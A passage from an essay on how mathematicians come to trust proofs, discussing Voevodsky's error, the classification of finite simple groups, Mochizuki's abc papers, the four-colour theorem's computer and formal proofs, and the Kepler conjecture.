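Voevodsky was in such a stand-off for fifteen years. Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem connecting two kinds of mathematical object, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample. Simpson couldn't show where their proof went wrong, so the mistake might have been in the counterexample. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered and dismissed a similar objection, and Voevodsky stayed sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. As he explained in the Nautilus article *In Mathematics,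 Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be*, they had proved the difficult cases and "never bothered to check" the simple one, in which the theorem is false.

Other mathematicians had stopped using the theorem after Simpson's paper, but nobody publicly challenged the theorem's authors. Specialists knew to doubt the theorem, but someone from another field who found it in a journal had no sign of trouble. This seems to be fairly common. One editor couldn't get anyone to comment on a paper, and learned at a party that the specialists doubted it but hadn't found a mistake.

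The obvious way to tell outsiders about an error is to publish a correction, but Joseph Grcar found in a 2013 survey that mathematicians publish few. Lamport points out that Grcar's data cover only papers with a published correction, and that Grcar thought authors report few of their errors through corrections. A low correction rate is therefore poor evidence that the literature is accurate. In Voevodsky's case, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* list now has a warning beside the false theorem, but someone who goes straight to the journal may never see it.

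Some mathematicians blame the journals. Cain (2007), in *Reliable Research Literature*, accuses certain editors of ignoring serious errors or obstructing corrections, and Stoimenow (2022) complains of complacency when someone questions a published result. Cain's accusations are general and Stoimenow argues from particular cases, so it is hard to tell how widespread the problem is.

### Whether use can establish a theorem

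De Millo and colleagues were mainly concerned with computer programs. Some computer scientists hoped to prove formally that programs do what they should. The essay argued that such proofs could never win people's confidence, because they are so long and dull that no one reads them, tells a colleague about them or adapts them to another problem. People could only believe them blindly or not at all. Many readers were delighted with the essay, including Pomerantz and Glazer (1979) in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Others thought it went too far, and Lipton (2019) recalls in *A Polemical Overreach?* that it was still drawing that complaint forty years later.

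Leslie Lamport objected, in a letter printed with those of Pomerantz and Glazer, that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that "a general election" cannot decide which. De Millo and colleagues could accept this, because their claim is about where confidence in a theorem comes from, not what makes it correct. They themselves say that mathematicians who come to regard a theorem as true take it to be derivable in formal logic.

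The social process can also produce confidence in false theorems, as it did in the Italian school of algebraic geometry. From the 1880s to the 1930s, its members published deep results, taught them and built on them. Later mathematicians judged the foundations unsound, and some of the results were false. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* recounts how Oscar Zariski and André Weil had to rebuild the subject on commutative algebra. The Italian geometers had done much of what De Millo and colleagues describe, but their shared standards of proof were too loose, so they tended to miss the same mistakes.

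It seems best to treat a theorem's use as evidence that a derivation exists. When many people rely on a theorem for different purposes and nothing goes wrong, a serious fault becomes less likely, particularly if some of them have gone through the proof. Mathematicians also now share formal proofs, rerun them and build on them, which makes those proofs part of the social process that De Millo and colleagues' essay predicted would exclude them.

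### Which gaps are acceptable

No published proof includes every step, because it would then be too long to read. Don Fallis, whose work Geist and colleagues discuss, distinguished two kinds of gap. In an enthymematic gap, the author has worked through the details and omits them for brevity. In an untraversed gap, the author hasn't directly verified that each statement follows from the earlier ones by basic inferences. An author who writes that a second case is "similar" may have worked through it or only glanced at it, and the reader can't tell which. Fallis observed that mathematicians sometimes accept untraversed gaps too.

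Line Edslev Andersen asked seven mathematicians how they referee, and her *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020) helps explain which gaps they let pass. Referees compare a claim with what they already know. They tend not to demand the details when the claim is what they would expect, but they look closely when it surprises them. Whether a gap is acceptable therefore depends on the reader. A beginner may be unable to fill in a step that any specialist could fill in within an hour, and journals publish for specialists.

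Specialists can misjudge how hard a gap is to fill. In 1986 Spencer Bloch published an influential paper on algebraic cycles, and Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. According to Voevodsky, a new proof replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of complex argument. It didn't become public until 1993, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

A reasonable rule would be to accept a gap in a proof if competent people could fill it when asked, and to test this by sometimes asking them to. This takes little work when only a few lines are missing, but one gap in the classification of finite simple groups took more than a thousand pages to fill.

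### A proof by a hundred authors

A group, in mathematics, is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A simple group is one that mathematicians cannot break down into smaller groups. The classification states that every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the rotations of a regular seven-sided figure;
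- an alternating group, which consists of the even rearrangements of five or more objects;
- a group of Lie type, from one of several infinite families built out of matrices;
- one of 26 sporadic groups, which fit into no family. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

The proof assumes that some simple group is missing from the list and considers the smallest such group. Every smaller simple group is then on the list, so the authors could infer a good deal about the missing group's internal structure. They divided the possible structures into cases and showed in each case that the group is on the list after all. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson settled a large part of the problem with a 255-page proof that every simple group with an odd number of elements is cyclic.

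The whole proof spans hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and estimates of its length range from 5,000 to more than 10,000 journal pages. Alma Steingart's history of the project, *A group theory of group theory* (2012), finds that much of the work circulated through personal and often informal communication rather than published proofs. In a passage Greiffenhagen quotes, she says the community had to act as a "sieve" that separated local errors from serious ones. Group theorists expected to find mistakes in so long a proof and to be able to repair most of them.

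Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the project, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one case was unfinished. It concerned the quasithin groups, which are, roughly, too small for the general methods to work. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on this case but had neither finished nor published them. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed the case in 2004, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages, and the list of groups did not have to change.

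Meanwhile Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had begun a second-generation proof, still incomplete, which simplifies the argument and collects it in one series of books. Steingart explains that the original proof was in danger of being "uninvented", because the articles would outlast the people who knew how to find them and fit them together. The new proof keeps the general strategy of the old one and shares some of its authors, so the two are not independent in the way that two proofs of quadratic reciprocity can be. But people who rewrite an argument have to work through it again, which is a better check than citing it.

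### Accepting the classification before 2004

In 1983 a mathematician in another field had good reason to accept the theorem on testimony, even though part of the evidence that the testimony implied did not exist. The project's leader had announced the theorem, other specialists agreed, and an outsider had no practical way to discover that one case rested on an unfinished manuscript.

The specialists are harder to defend. In *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs* (2005), Aschbacher recalled that in the mid-1980s he would have called the classification a theorem. Ten years later he often still called it one, although he knew by then that, strictly speaking, it wasn't. The number theorist Jean-Pierre Serre said in a 2003 interview that specialists had told him there was no gap, only something that nobody had written up yet, and that he could see no difference between the two.

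Group theorists had good reasons to believe the list was right. They had dealt with every case except the quasithin one, and no one had found signs of a new sporadic group since the mid-1970s. These reasons justified confidence in a conjecture, much like number theorists' reasons for believing the Riemann hypothesis, but they weren't a proof, and the missing part took two experts years of work. A quasithin group missing from the list would also have left gaps in the other cases. Their proofs assume that all smaller simple groups are on the list, so they would not have covered any larger group that contained the new one.

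Believing the classification therefore seems to have been rational throughout, but accepting it without qualification does not seem to have been rational for anyone who knew about the gap. Until 2004, the specialists could have said "assuming the quasithin case." Many authors similarly stated in their papers that a result depended on the classification. This took only a line, and if someone had found a new group, others would have known which theorems to recheck. By the 1990s the specialists met Hardwig's requirement that a witness know where their own knowledge stops, and outsiders needed them to state that limit.

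### Does the group know?

Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021), use Steingart's history to argue that any account of how mathematicians know the classification must include its social side. If knowing a theorem requires having surveyed its proof, then probably no individual has ever known the classification, and if anyone does, it is the group. If one can instead know a theorem on other people's word, many individuals may know it, but only because a hundred authors did their parts and somebody fitted the parts together correctly.

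The quasithin case is a problem for the sceptic who sees only separate knowledge and trust here, because it shows that the separate knowledge isn't enough. In 1983 each specialist may have known their own part of the proof well, but the record of which parts were finished was wrong, and a specialist could not have discovered this by rechecking their own theorem. If a group can know the classification, its members must keep track of the whole proof as well as know its parts.

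The danger of uninvention supports the same conclusion. Every article could survive without anyone being able to say which ones the proof needs, or in what order. Each lemma might still have a reader who understood it, but it would be odd to say that the community knew the classification, since it would have to work out the proof again from those articles. Until the classification was formalized in 2026, a few ageing experts were the main safeguard against this.

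A reader's decision to accept the theorem should depend on whether anyone can name who checked each part, and whether those checkers would admit it if they had not finished.

### A published proof that mathematicians did not accept

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The conjecture compares c with r, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30, much smaller than c. The conjecture is that such cases are rare. More exactly, for any ε > 0, only finitely many triples have c > r^(1+ε).

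Mochizuki developed his own theory to prove the abc conjecture, and other number theorists found his papers extremely hard to follow. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in the proof of Corollary 3.12 and said they thought no small change could repair it. The proof uses several copies of the real numbers. Scholze and Stix argued that if these copies are identified with each other consistently, the inequality Mochizuki needs becomes empty. Mochizuki replied that the copies have to stay distinct and that his critics' simplifications had removed the point of the theory.

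The papers came out in 2021 in the journal of Mochizuki's own institute, of which he is chief editor. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* notes that a special committee, from which he was excluded, decided to publish them. Publication didn't settle whether the proof is correct. Some mathematicians believe it, others think it is flawed, and many suspend judgement.

Mathematicians had reasons for accepting the classification for two decades with a case missing while withholding acceptance from the abc papers, which referees had passed. Many people who had not helped write the classification had learned its methods and used its partial results, and no expert had given a reason to think the missing case would fail. Few outsiders could restate the abc argument or apply it elsewhere, and two who had studied it closely named the step where they thought it failed.

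De Millo and colleagues can explain why confidence didn't spread, since most of the audience never absorbed the proof, but their account doesn't help anyone decide whether Corollary 3.12 follows. A number theorist who can't assess that step has good reason to suspend judgement, as Hardwig advised laymen to do when experts disagree. The journal's decision to publish shows that its referees were satisfied, but the number theorist needs to know how they answered Scholze and Stix's objection.

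## The four-colour theorem and computation inside a proof

Scholze and Stix could name the step in Mochizuki's papers that they thought failed, because it was written out. Nobody has read most of the steps behind the four-colour theorem, because a computer carried them out. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always differ, provided each country is in one piece and countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours. A newcomer can follow the plan of Appel and Haken's 1976 proof and see from it fairly exactly what a reader has to take on trust.

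### Kempe's proof and its mistake

Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852 that four colours were enough for the counties of England, and asked whether they are enough for every map. Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof by contradiction in 1879, which Wilson (2016) describes in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*. Kempe assumed that some maps need five colours and considered one of these with the fewest countries. Four colours are then enough for every map with fewer countries. He tried to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist.

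It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner, counting the area outside as a country. Suppose there are C countries, B borders and P corners. Euler's formula for maps is

C + P = B + 2

Three borders end at each corner and each border has two ends, so 3P = 2B. Together these equations give 2B = 6C − 12. Every border belongs to two countries, so 2B is also the total we get by counting each country's borders and adding up the counts. The average country therefore has slightly fewer than six borders, and at least one country has five or fewer. (Graph theorists usually replace each country with a point, called a vertex, and join neighbours with a line. In their terms, some vertex has degree at most five.)

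Kempe shrank this country to a point and coloured the rest of the map with four colours, which must be possible because the rest has fewer countries. If the missing country has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is left over for it.

If the missing country has four neighbours, they may use up all four colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around it. The red neighbour and every country you can reach from it by passing only through red and green countries form a red–green chain. If this chain doesn't include the green neighbour, you can swap red and green throughout it. The colouring is still correct, the red neighbour is now green, and red is free for the missing country. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue–yellow chain that starts at the blue neighbour then can't reach the yellow neighbour,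 so swapping blue and yellow along it frees blue.

With five neighbours, one colour appears twice, so suppose they are red, blue, yellow, green and blue, in order. If the red–yellow chain from the red neighbour doesn't reach the yellow one, swapping the two colours along that chain frees red. The same is true of the red–green chain and the green neighbour. The case is harder if both chains reach those neighbours. The red–yellow chain then separates the first blue neighbour from the green one, so Kempe swapped blue and green along the chain from that blue neighbour, turning it green. The red–green chain separates the second blue neighbour from the yellow one, so he swapped blue and yellow in the same way, turning it yellow. Together, the two swaps seemed to free blue.

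Each swap is fine by itself, but the two walls can cross at a red country. The first swap may then turn part of the red–green wall blue, making the second swap unsafe. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890. He also showed that Kempe's method proves that five colours are enough. With a fifth colour, the argument for four neighbours, which needs only one swap, also works for five.

Quanta Magazine (2023) calls Kempe's proof convincing and notes that mathematicians accepted it for over a decade. The proof appeared in a good journal and was short enough for anyone to survey in an afternoon. Being surveyable made its mistake possible to find, but finding it still took eleven years.

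### Unavoidable and reducible configurations

Kempe's proof was flawed, but its plan was sound. A configuration is a group of adjoining countries with specified numbers of borders. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every map that could be a smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if no smallest counterexample can contain it. An unavoidable list made up entirely of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of the configurations, and reducibility rules that out.

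Kempe's list consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five borders. Euler's formula makes the list unavoidable, and Kempe's swaps show that all but the last are reducible. Later mathematicians therefore tried to replace the five-sided country, or pentagon, with larger configurations. In 1904 Paul Wernicke proved that if a map has no country with four borders or fewer, it must contain either two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon.

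Heinrich Heesch later invented a method, now called discharging, that proves results of this kind. To prove Wernicke's result, suppose a map has neither pair, so each pentagon touches only countries with seven or more borders. Give each country with k borders a charge of 6 − k. A pentagon has charge 1, a hexagon 0, a heptagon −1, and so on. The charges add up to 6C − 2B, which is 12 by the earlier calculation.

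We now move a fifth of a unit from each pentagon to each of its five neighbours. The total is still 12. Pentagons and hexagons now have no charge. A country with k ≥ 7 borders can't have two pentagons side by side among its neighbours, so at most half of its neighbours are pentagons and it gains at most k/10. Its charge is then at most 6 − k + k/10, which is negative. So no country has a positive charge, yet the charges add up to 12, which is impossible.

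In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. Six countries form a ring around the diamond, and there are 31 essentially different ways to colour them. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and the other fifteen do so after some of Kempe's swaps. So however the rest of the map is coloured, the diamond can be filled in.

A person can check 31 cases, but the number of colourings roughly triples with each country added to the ring, reaching 22,144 for a ring of 12 and 199,291 for a ring of 14. E. F. Moore constructed a map that contains no reducible configuration with a ring of 11 or fewer, so any proof of this type must include at least one configuration with a ring of 12 or more. Wilson concludes that nobody is likely to find such a proof that doesn't use a computer.

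### What people checked and what the computer checked

Heesch believed that an unavoidable list of reducible configurations existed, and in the 1940s he thought it might involve about ten thousand cases. He and Karl Dürre began testing configurations by computer in the 1960s. In September 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto showed that the whole theorem would follow if one particular configuration, the "horseshoe", could be reduced by swaps alone. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations that could be reduced this way. Shimamoto asked for a recheck anyway, and after 26 hours the computer returned a negative result. By then Haken had told people about the supposed proof.

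Appel and Haken concentrated on finding the unavoidable list. According to Wilson, they ended up with 487 rules for moving charge around a map, and applied them by hand to about 10,000 neighbourhoods where charge was positive. When they met an awkward configuration, they had the computer test it for reducibility. If the test took too long, they abandoned it and looked for a replacement configuration. An unfinished test therefore did not harm the proof, but a false report that a configuration was reducible would have.

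Appel and Haken's preprint of July 1976 listed 1,936 configurations. They cut this to 1,482 in the version published in 1977 by removing duplicates and other superfluous entries, and later reduced it to 1,405. The work took about 1,200 hours of computer time. The proof combined a large hand calculation with a large machine calculation, and the two had different weaknesses.

A person can check the reducibility of small configurations, although *the four color theorem* (2009) suggests that checking even one configuration is impossible for a human. Birkhoff handled the diamond, and Heesch reported in 1948 that about 500 configurations had been done at a rate of roughly one a day. But Appel and Haken estimated that checking the computer's output for one of the harder configurations would take a person five years of 40-hour weeks.

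People could check the hand calculation, but only barely. Haken, Appel and Haken's daughter Dorothea read each other's sections for months. Appel's daughter Laurel then went through 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typographical. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the rest took five days to repair. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, found a mistake in the discharging argument that took Haken two weeks to fix. Someone also found a drawing error in one configuration. Wilson knows of no other significant error.

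Haken took the quick repairs as a sign of "incredible stability". If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he and Appel could easily find others to replace it, so in effect they had thousands of proofs. This is a good reason to think that isolated errors would not undermine the theorem. It is less reassuring about a fault in the reducibility program itself, which might wrongly pass many configurations, including the replacements.

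Other people's work gave some protection against that. The journal chose Frank Allaire to referee the reducibility part. He had nearly completed a rival proof and had better methods for testing reducibility than Appel and Haken did. Heesch sent Haken a list of 2,669 configurations he had found to be reducible. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging part, and Appel spent much of a sabbatical going through the argument with him step by step, a closer reading than most papers get.

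Mathematicians were still uneasy. Appel recalled that at one early presentation, people over forty "could not be convinced that a proof by computer could be correct", while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct. More errors were found in the pages than in the computer's output, which supports the younger group, but people had also checked the pages more closely than the output, which they couldn't read.

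### Tymoczko's argument

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. Proofs, as traditionally understood, are convincing, surveyable and formalizable.
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalizable, but it isn't surveyable, because no one could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
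3. Confidence in the computer depends on "a complex set of empirical factors", so the computer run works like an experiment.
4. The theorem is therefore the first that people know a posteriori, meaning partly through experience, and the concept of proof has to change to allow for this.

He also thought that several common beliefs were no longer true: that mathematicians know all theorems a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content and relies only on proofs, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

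The second step has a factual problem. In 1979 some mathematicians found the proof convincing and others did not, and the doubts lasted. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas took up the problem in the 1990s, they reported that mathematicians had never fully accepted the proof. They were less worried by the unsurveyable computer part than by the part on paper, which people were supposed to be able to survey and check by hand.

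Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, since he sometimes seems to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes checking every step. Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability helps here. Nobody can survey the reducibility calculations locally, but one person can grasp the overall plan and see why it would prove the theorem if the calculations are right. The situation is reversed for the classification of finite simple groups. Being able to grasp the plan is an advantage because readers know exactly what the computer has to get right.

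The computer run doesn't look like an experiment under Wittgenstein's contrast between proofs and experiments, because a correct run can have only one outcome. If two computers give different answers about whether a configuration is reducible, at least one of the computers or their programs is at fault. When this happened with the horseshoe, nobody concluded that its reducibility varied from run to run.

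In 1987 Stuart Shanker went further than Tymoczko and denied that there was a proof at all. He held that Appel and Haken had solved the four-colour problem empirically and described their procedure, but that a description of a procedure is not a proof. Secco and Pereira answer that the description of an algorithm also serves as a rule for carrying it out. A person who followed the rule by hand, however boring and hopeless the task, would be calculating, just as the machine was. This seems right, but it doesn't explain how people who haven't followed the rule can know what the result would be.

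### Replies to Tymoczko

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if you can't follow it. If a computer uses the same methods, its proof isn't a new kind of proof just because nobody can follow it. Worries about mistakes are worries about whether the proof is correct. Teller's distinction removes Tymoczko's reason for changing the concept of proof, but it doesn't solve the problem of warrant, because a correct proof inside a machine gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion until they have some reason to think the proof is correct.

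Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that using a computer introduces something empirical into the proof, but denied that this was new. To be convinced of the total when you add up a long column of figures, you have to believe that you made no slip and that you read the answer correctly, and both beliefs are about what happened on a particular occasion. Hume had made much the same point about merchants and their accounts. If this is enough to make a result empirical, a great deal of mathematics was already empirical before 1976.

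Someone adding up a short column of numbers can arguably see that each step is right, without needing a separate belief about their own reliability. This is harder to claim for longer calculations. Someone whose calculation fills 700 pages relies on notes, earlier verdicts and other people's checking. Appel and Haken's hand calculation depended on this kind of trust as much as the computer's did.

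Edward Swart, who had worked with Allaire on reducibility, compared the proof with other proofs by exhaustion. Such a proof shows that a theorem holds if every case on some list has a certain property, establishes that the list is complete, and checks the cases. A person may be able to check a short list mentally and a long one may need a computer, but the logic is the same. Swart also pointed out that people, unlike computers, get tired and lose concentration. Yet he also called the result an "agnogram" instead of a theorem. Perhaps the best way to reconcile these views is to say that the proof was of a familiar kind, but people had not yet checked it well enough to be sure of it.

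Dag Prawitz later separated two claims that Tymoczko had treated as one. Prawitz agreed that anyone who relies on a computer knows the theorem only a posteriori. It doesn't follow that they know it less securely, because a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. Tymoczko's fourth belief, about certainty, was in any case doubtful for long proofs, as the history of Kempe's short proof suggests.

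These replies suggest that the change in 1976 was smaller than Tymoczko thought, but it was still a change. A chain of deference in mathematics normally ends with someone who has followed every step of the proof. For the four-colour theorem, it ends with people who have followed the plan, studied the program and seen its output. They have good evidence that every step is correct, though they haven't followed them all. Hardwig's principle that somebody must have the evidence still holds, but the evidence is partly about a machine.

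### Burge on believing a computer

Tyler Burge denied that relying on a computer proof makes mathematical knowledge a posteriori. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), he started from a general entitlement to believe what others say. He based this entitlement on two premises: that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that reason aims at truth.

People need eyes or ears to receive a message, but Burge argued that perception gives them access to the message without being part of what justifies the belief. He compared it to memory in a long proof. Someone on the last page depends on remembering the first, but that doesn't turn their knowledge of the theorem into knowledge about their own past. Descartes would have disagreed about memory. Burge then extended the entitlement to computers, on the grounds that they embody their makers' reasoning and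 so can also be resources for reason. On this view, someone who accepts the four-colour theorem based on a computer's result may know it a priori. Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey have since extended the argument to AI systems.

The usual objection to Burge's view that a computer proof can give people a priori knowledge is that a computer's reliability is a fact about the physical world, which people can learn only by experience. Burge could answer that a belief may depend on a fact without that fact being the believer's reason. A mathematician's proof also depends on a working brain, but facts about the brain are not among its premises. So Burge's position is coherent, and whether to call the knowledge a priori may depend on how much it matters that believers have access to the reasoning themselves.

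Burge's account gives less guidance on when to accept a result. The entitlement lapses when there are grounds for doubt, and in 1976 there were many, including a century of false proofs and the horseshoe. People addressed those doubts by checking pages, rerunning programs and comparing lists, all of which produced empirical evidence. Burge could say that this evidence merely restored an a priori entitlement, but a sensible mathematician still wanted to know how good the evidence was.

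The entitlement is also too easy to obtain. A reader of Kempe's paper in 1885 would have found an intelligible argument from a rational source and no known reason to doubt it. A faulty program that reported every configuration as reducible would have printed equally intelligible messages. Burge didn't claim that an entitlement guarantees truth, so neither case refutes him. But a community deciding whether to build on a theorem needs to distinguish well-checked results from badly checked ones, and the entitlement covers both until someone finds a problem.

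### The proof of 1997

In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994) explain that they set out to convince themselves the theorem was true, "mainly for our own peace of mind". They tried to read Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up. Checking reducibility would have meant writing a lot of software and typing in descriptions of about 1,400 graphs. As far as they knew, no one had made a complete independent check of the part done by hand. They decided it would be easier and more fun to make up their own proof. It took them a year, and they published it in 1997.

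They kept the general plan but used only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. (By their count, Appel and Haken had used over 300 rules, though Wilson gives the number as 487.) They also avoided the cases in which a configuration wraps around and meets itself, which had caused much of the complication in the earlier proof.

The reducibility part still needed a computer. They wrote the unavoidability argument so formally that a computer could check it in minutes, and a person could check it by hand in a few months. They made the programs and data public, and Wilson notes that anyone could verify the whole proof on a home computer within a few hours.

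The 1997 proof was a strong answer to the worry that Appel and Haken had made an unnoticed mistake. It had a different list, different rules and new programs, so a slip in the old hand calculation would not affect it. A mistake in the plan that both proofs share would, but that plan is short and many people have studied it. Appel had argued in 1984 that a proof by computer can be "easily replicable", since a doubter can inspect the program, check the inputs and write their own program. The 1997 proof came much closer to this than his own had.

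Tymoczko's complaint about surveyability still applied to the reducibility part. Readers also had to be convinced that the programs did what the paper said. Rerunning a program tests the machine but not the code, so a faulty program can give the same wrong answer on a thousand computers. Writing a new program tests the code too, provided the second programmer doesn't misunderstand the task in the same way as the first.

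### Gonthier's formal proof

In 2005 Georges Gonthier reported in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) had checked a complete proof, based largely on that of Robertson and colleagues. He had written about 60,000 lines in Coq's formal language, covering the ordinary mathematics as well as the calculations, so nobody had to trust that the parts fitted together.

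Gonthier wrote the reducibility test inside Coq and proved, with Coq checking each inference, that any configuration that passes the test is reducible. Coq then ran the test. A reader who trusts Coq does not have to check the test for programming mistakes, because a mistake that let through an irreducible configuration would have made the correctness proof fail.

In 1979, Tymoczko granted that the four-colour proof could be formalized, but this was still only an expectation. Gonthier confirmed it by formalizing a proof that no one could survey. His work answers the worry about hidden errors in the program and the hand calculation far better than more reading could have. Wilson writes that the doubters could at last consider the theorem proved.

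Gonthier's Coq proof doesn't make the theorem surveyable, and nobody learned the steps by having Coq check them. People also still rely on a physical machine and on Coq's kernel, the small part of the software that decides whether a proof is correct. Anyone who thought that such reliance makes knowledge a posteriori will still think so. But little can now go wrong unnoticed, and that matters more to a community deciding whether to use the theorem than whether its knowledge is a priori or a posteriori.

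A reader must also know what the formal statement means. rocq-community's *The Four Color Theorem*, the publicly maintained version of the proof, includes definitions of the real numbers and of basic plane topology. Coq can check that a statement follows from these definitions, but people have to judge whether the formal definition of a map matches what they mean by a map. A competent person can do this by reading the definitions, which is much less work than surveying the proof.

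### A proof from 2026

Mathematicians have kept looking for other proofs. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) attributes such searches to the dissatisfaction mathematicians can feel even after a problem is solved, for instance when the proof is too convoluted or doesn't explain why the theorem is true. The new proof relies more heavily on computation than its predecessors. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) use more than 8,200 configurations and point out that no human needs to look at any of them.

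Earlier proofs of the four-colour theorem showed that every relevant map contains at least one reducible configuration, or else a short loop of countries that serves the same purpose. The new proof establishes a stronger result, that the number of these grows in proportion to the size of the map. A program can therefore simplify the map in many places at once and colour a map of n countries in time proportional to n log n, rather than n² as with the 1997 method.

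There were more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, too many for the computer to check one at a time, so the team designed an algorithm that sorts them into groups, each small enough to analyse as a whole. All the checks took a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores.

The team has not produced a formal proof. They explain that one would need a proof system with an accepted formal account of C++, which they used for speed, and that their calculation is much larger than Gonthier's. These obstacles are practical and may not last. For now, they ask readers to check the mathematical argument that the algorithms do what is needed, then check that the C++ code follows the detailed outline in the paper, and finally run the code. The second check needs no knowledge of why the algorithms work, so different people can do the first two.

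They also asked Google's Gemini to check the proof, while noting that this was "no guarantee of correctness". The stronger theorem depends on this work, but the four-colour theorem itself doesn't depend on any of it, since Gonthier's proof already covers it. For now the stronger theorem has roughly the kind of support the four-colour theorem had in 1997, when anyone could read the argument and rerun the programs but no proof assistant had checked that the programs were right.

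## The Kepler conjecture and the limits of refereeing

A referee can compare a short program with its description on paper. The programs behind the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture were so long that twelve referees gave up after several years, although they had found nothing wrong.

The conjecture is about packing equal balls. Grocers stack oranges in layers, with each orange in a hollow of the layer below, and Johannes Kepler wrote in 1611 that no other arrangement would fit more balls into the same container. In this stacking the balls fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. To make this share precise, mathematicians measure it inside a large container and let the container grow, so that the gaps along its walls stop mattering. The conjecture is that no arrangement, however irregular, does better. (Some do equally well, because you can shift whole layers sideways into a different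 set of hollows.)

Carl Friedrich Gauss knew the conjecture holds for balls arranged in a regular lattice, so the difficulty lies with irregular arrangements. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed a full proof, and Thomas Hales published counterexamples to Hsiang's work. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the dispute made the field "toxic" for a few years. When Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998, Hales hoped this history would encourage a journal to publish it quickly.

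### How the proof works

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so the proof first reduces the problem to one ball and its neighbours. It divides space into pieces, one for each ball, and shows that no ball fills too much of its piece. The obvious division assigns each point to the ball whose centre is nearest, and this leads to a proof for discs in the plane. It fails in three dimensions because a ball's piece can be a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller than the piece around each ball in the grocer's stacking, so the ball fills more than 74 per cent of its piece. Hales spent years designing other divisions before finding one that worked.

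The next step describes the neighbours of a ball as a network, with a point for each neighbour and a line between any two points that are close enough together. Hales worked out a long list of conditions that the network must satisfy if the packing is a counterexample. A computer then listed all the networks that satisfy them, about 5,000 in total.

For each listed network, which is only a pattern, the proof has to show that no real balls can form it without breaking the rules. The distances and angles between the balls would have to satisfy many inequalities, most of them awkward to solve. The software simplifies them by replacing each awkward quantity with a new variable. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the inequalities x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Replacing x² with y, and keeping only the fact that y is at least 4, means that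 x + y must be at least 6 and at most 3, which is impossible. Dropping information never rules out a solution, so if the simplified problem has none, neither does the original. The simplified problems are linear programs, which computers solve quickly. If one did have a solution, the computer split it into cases and tried again. There were about 100,000 linear programs.

The proof also relies on about a thousand inequalities involving up to six variables, because six edge lengths determine a tetrahedron. A computer normally rounds its numbers, and a rounding error could make a false inequality look true. Hales and Ferguson avoided this with interval arithmetic, in which the computer represents each number by a range that is certain to contain it, such as 3.14 to 3.15 for π. At each step it rounds the bottom of the range down and the top up.

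Suppose you want to prove that x − arctan x is positive whenever x is between 1 and 2. Over that range, arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22. These bounds still allow negative values, but you can get better ones by cutting the range in half. For x between 1 and 1.5, arctan x is below 0.99, so the difference is above 0.01. For x between 1.5 and 2, the difference is at least 0.39. These two short calculations cover infinitely many values of x. With six variables the number of pieces can become enormous, so Hales and Ferguson used sharper estimates that needed fewer cuts. They also wrote separate programs and compared the results, because interval arithmetic doesn't catch a mistyped formula.

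The proof came to 250 pages of text and more than three gigabytes of code and data. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) counts over 50,000 lines of Hales's code, in several programming languages, and 137,000 lines of Ferguson's. The 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines.

### The referees' report

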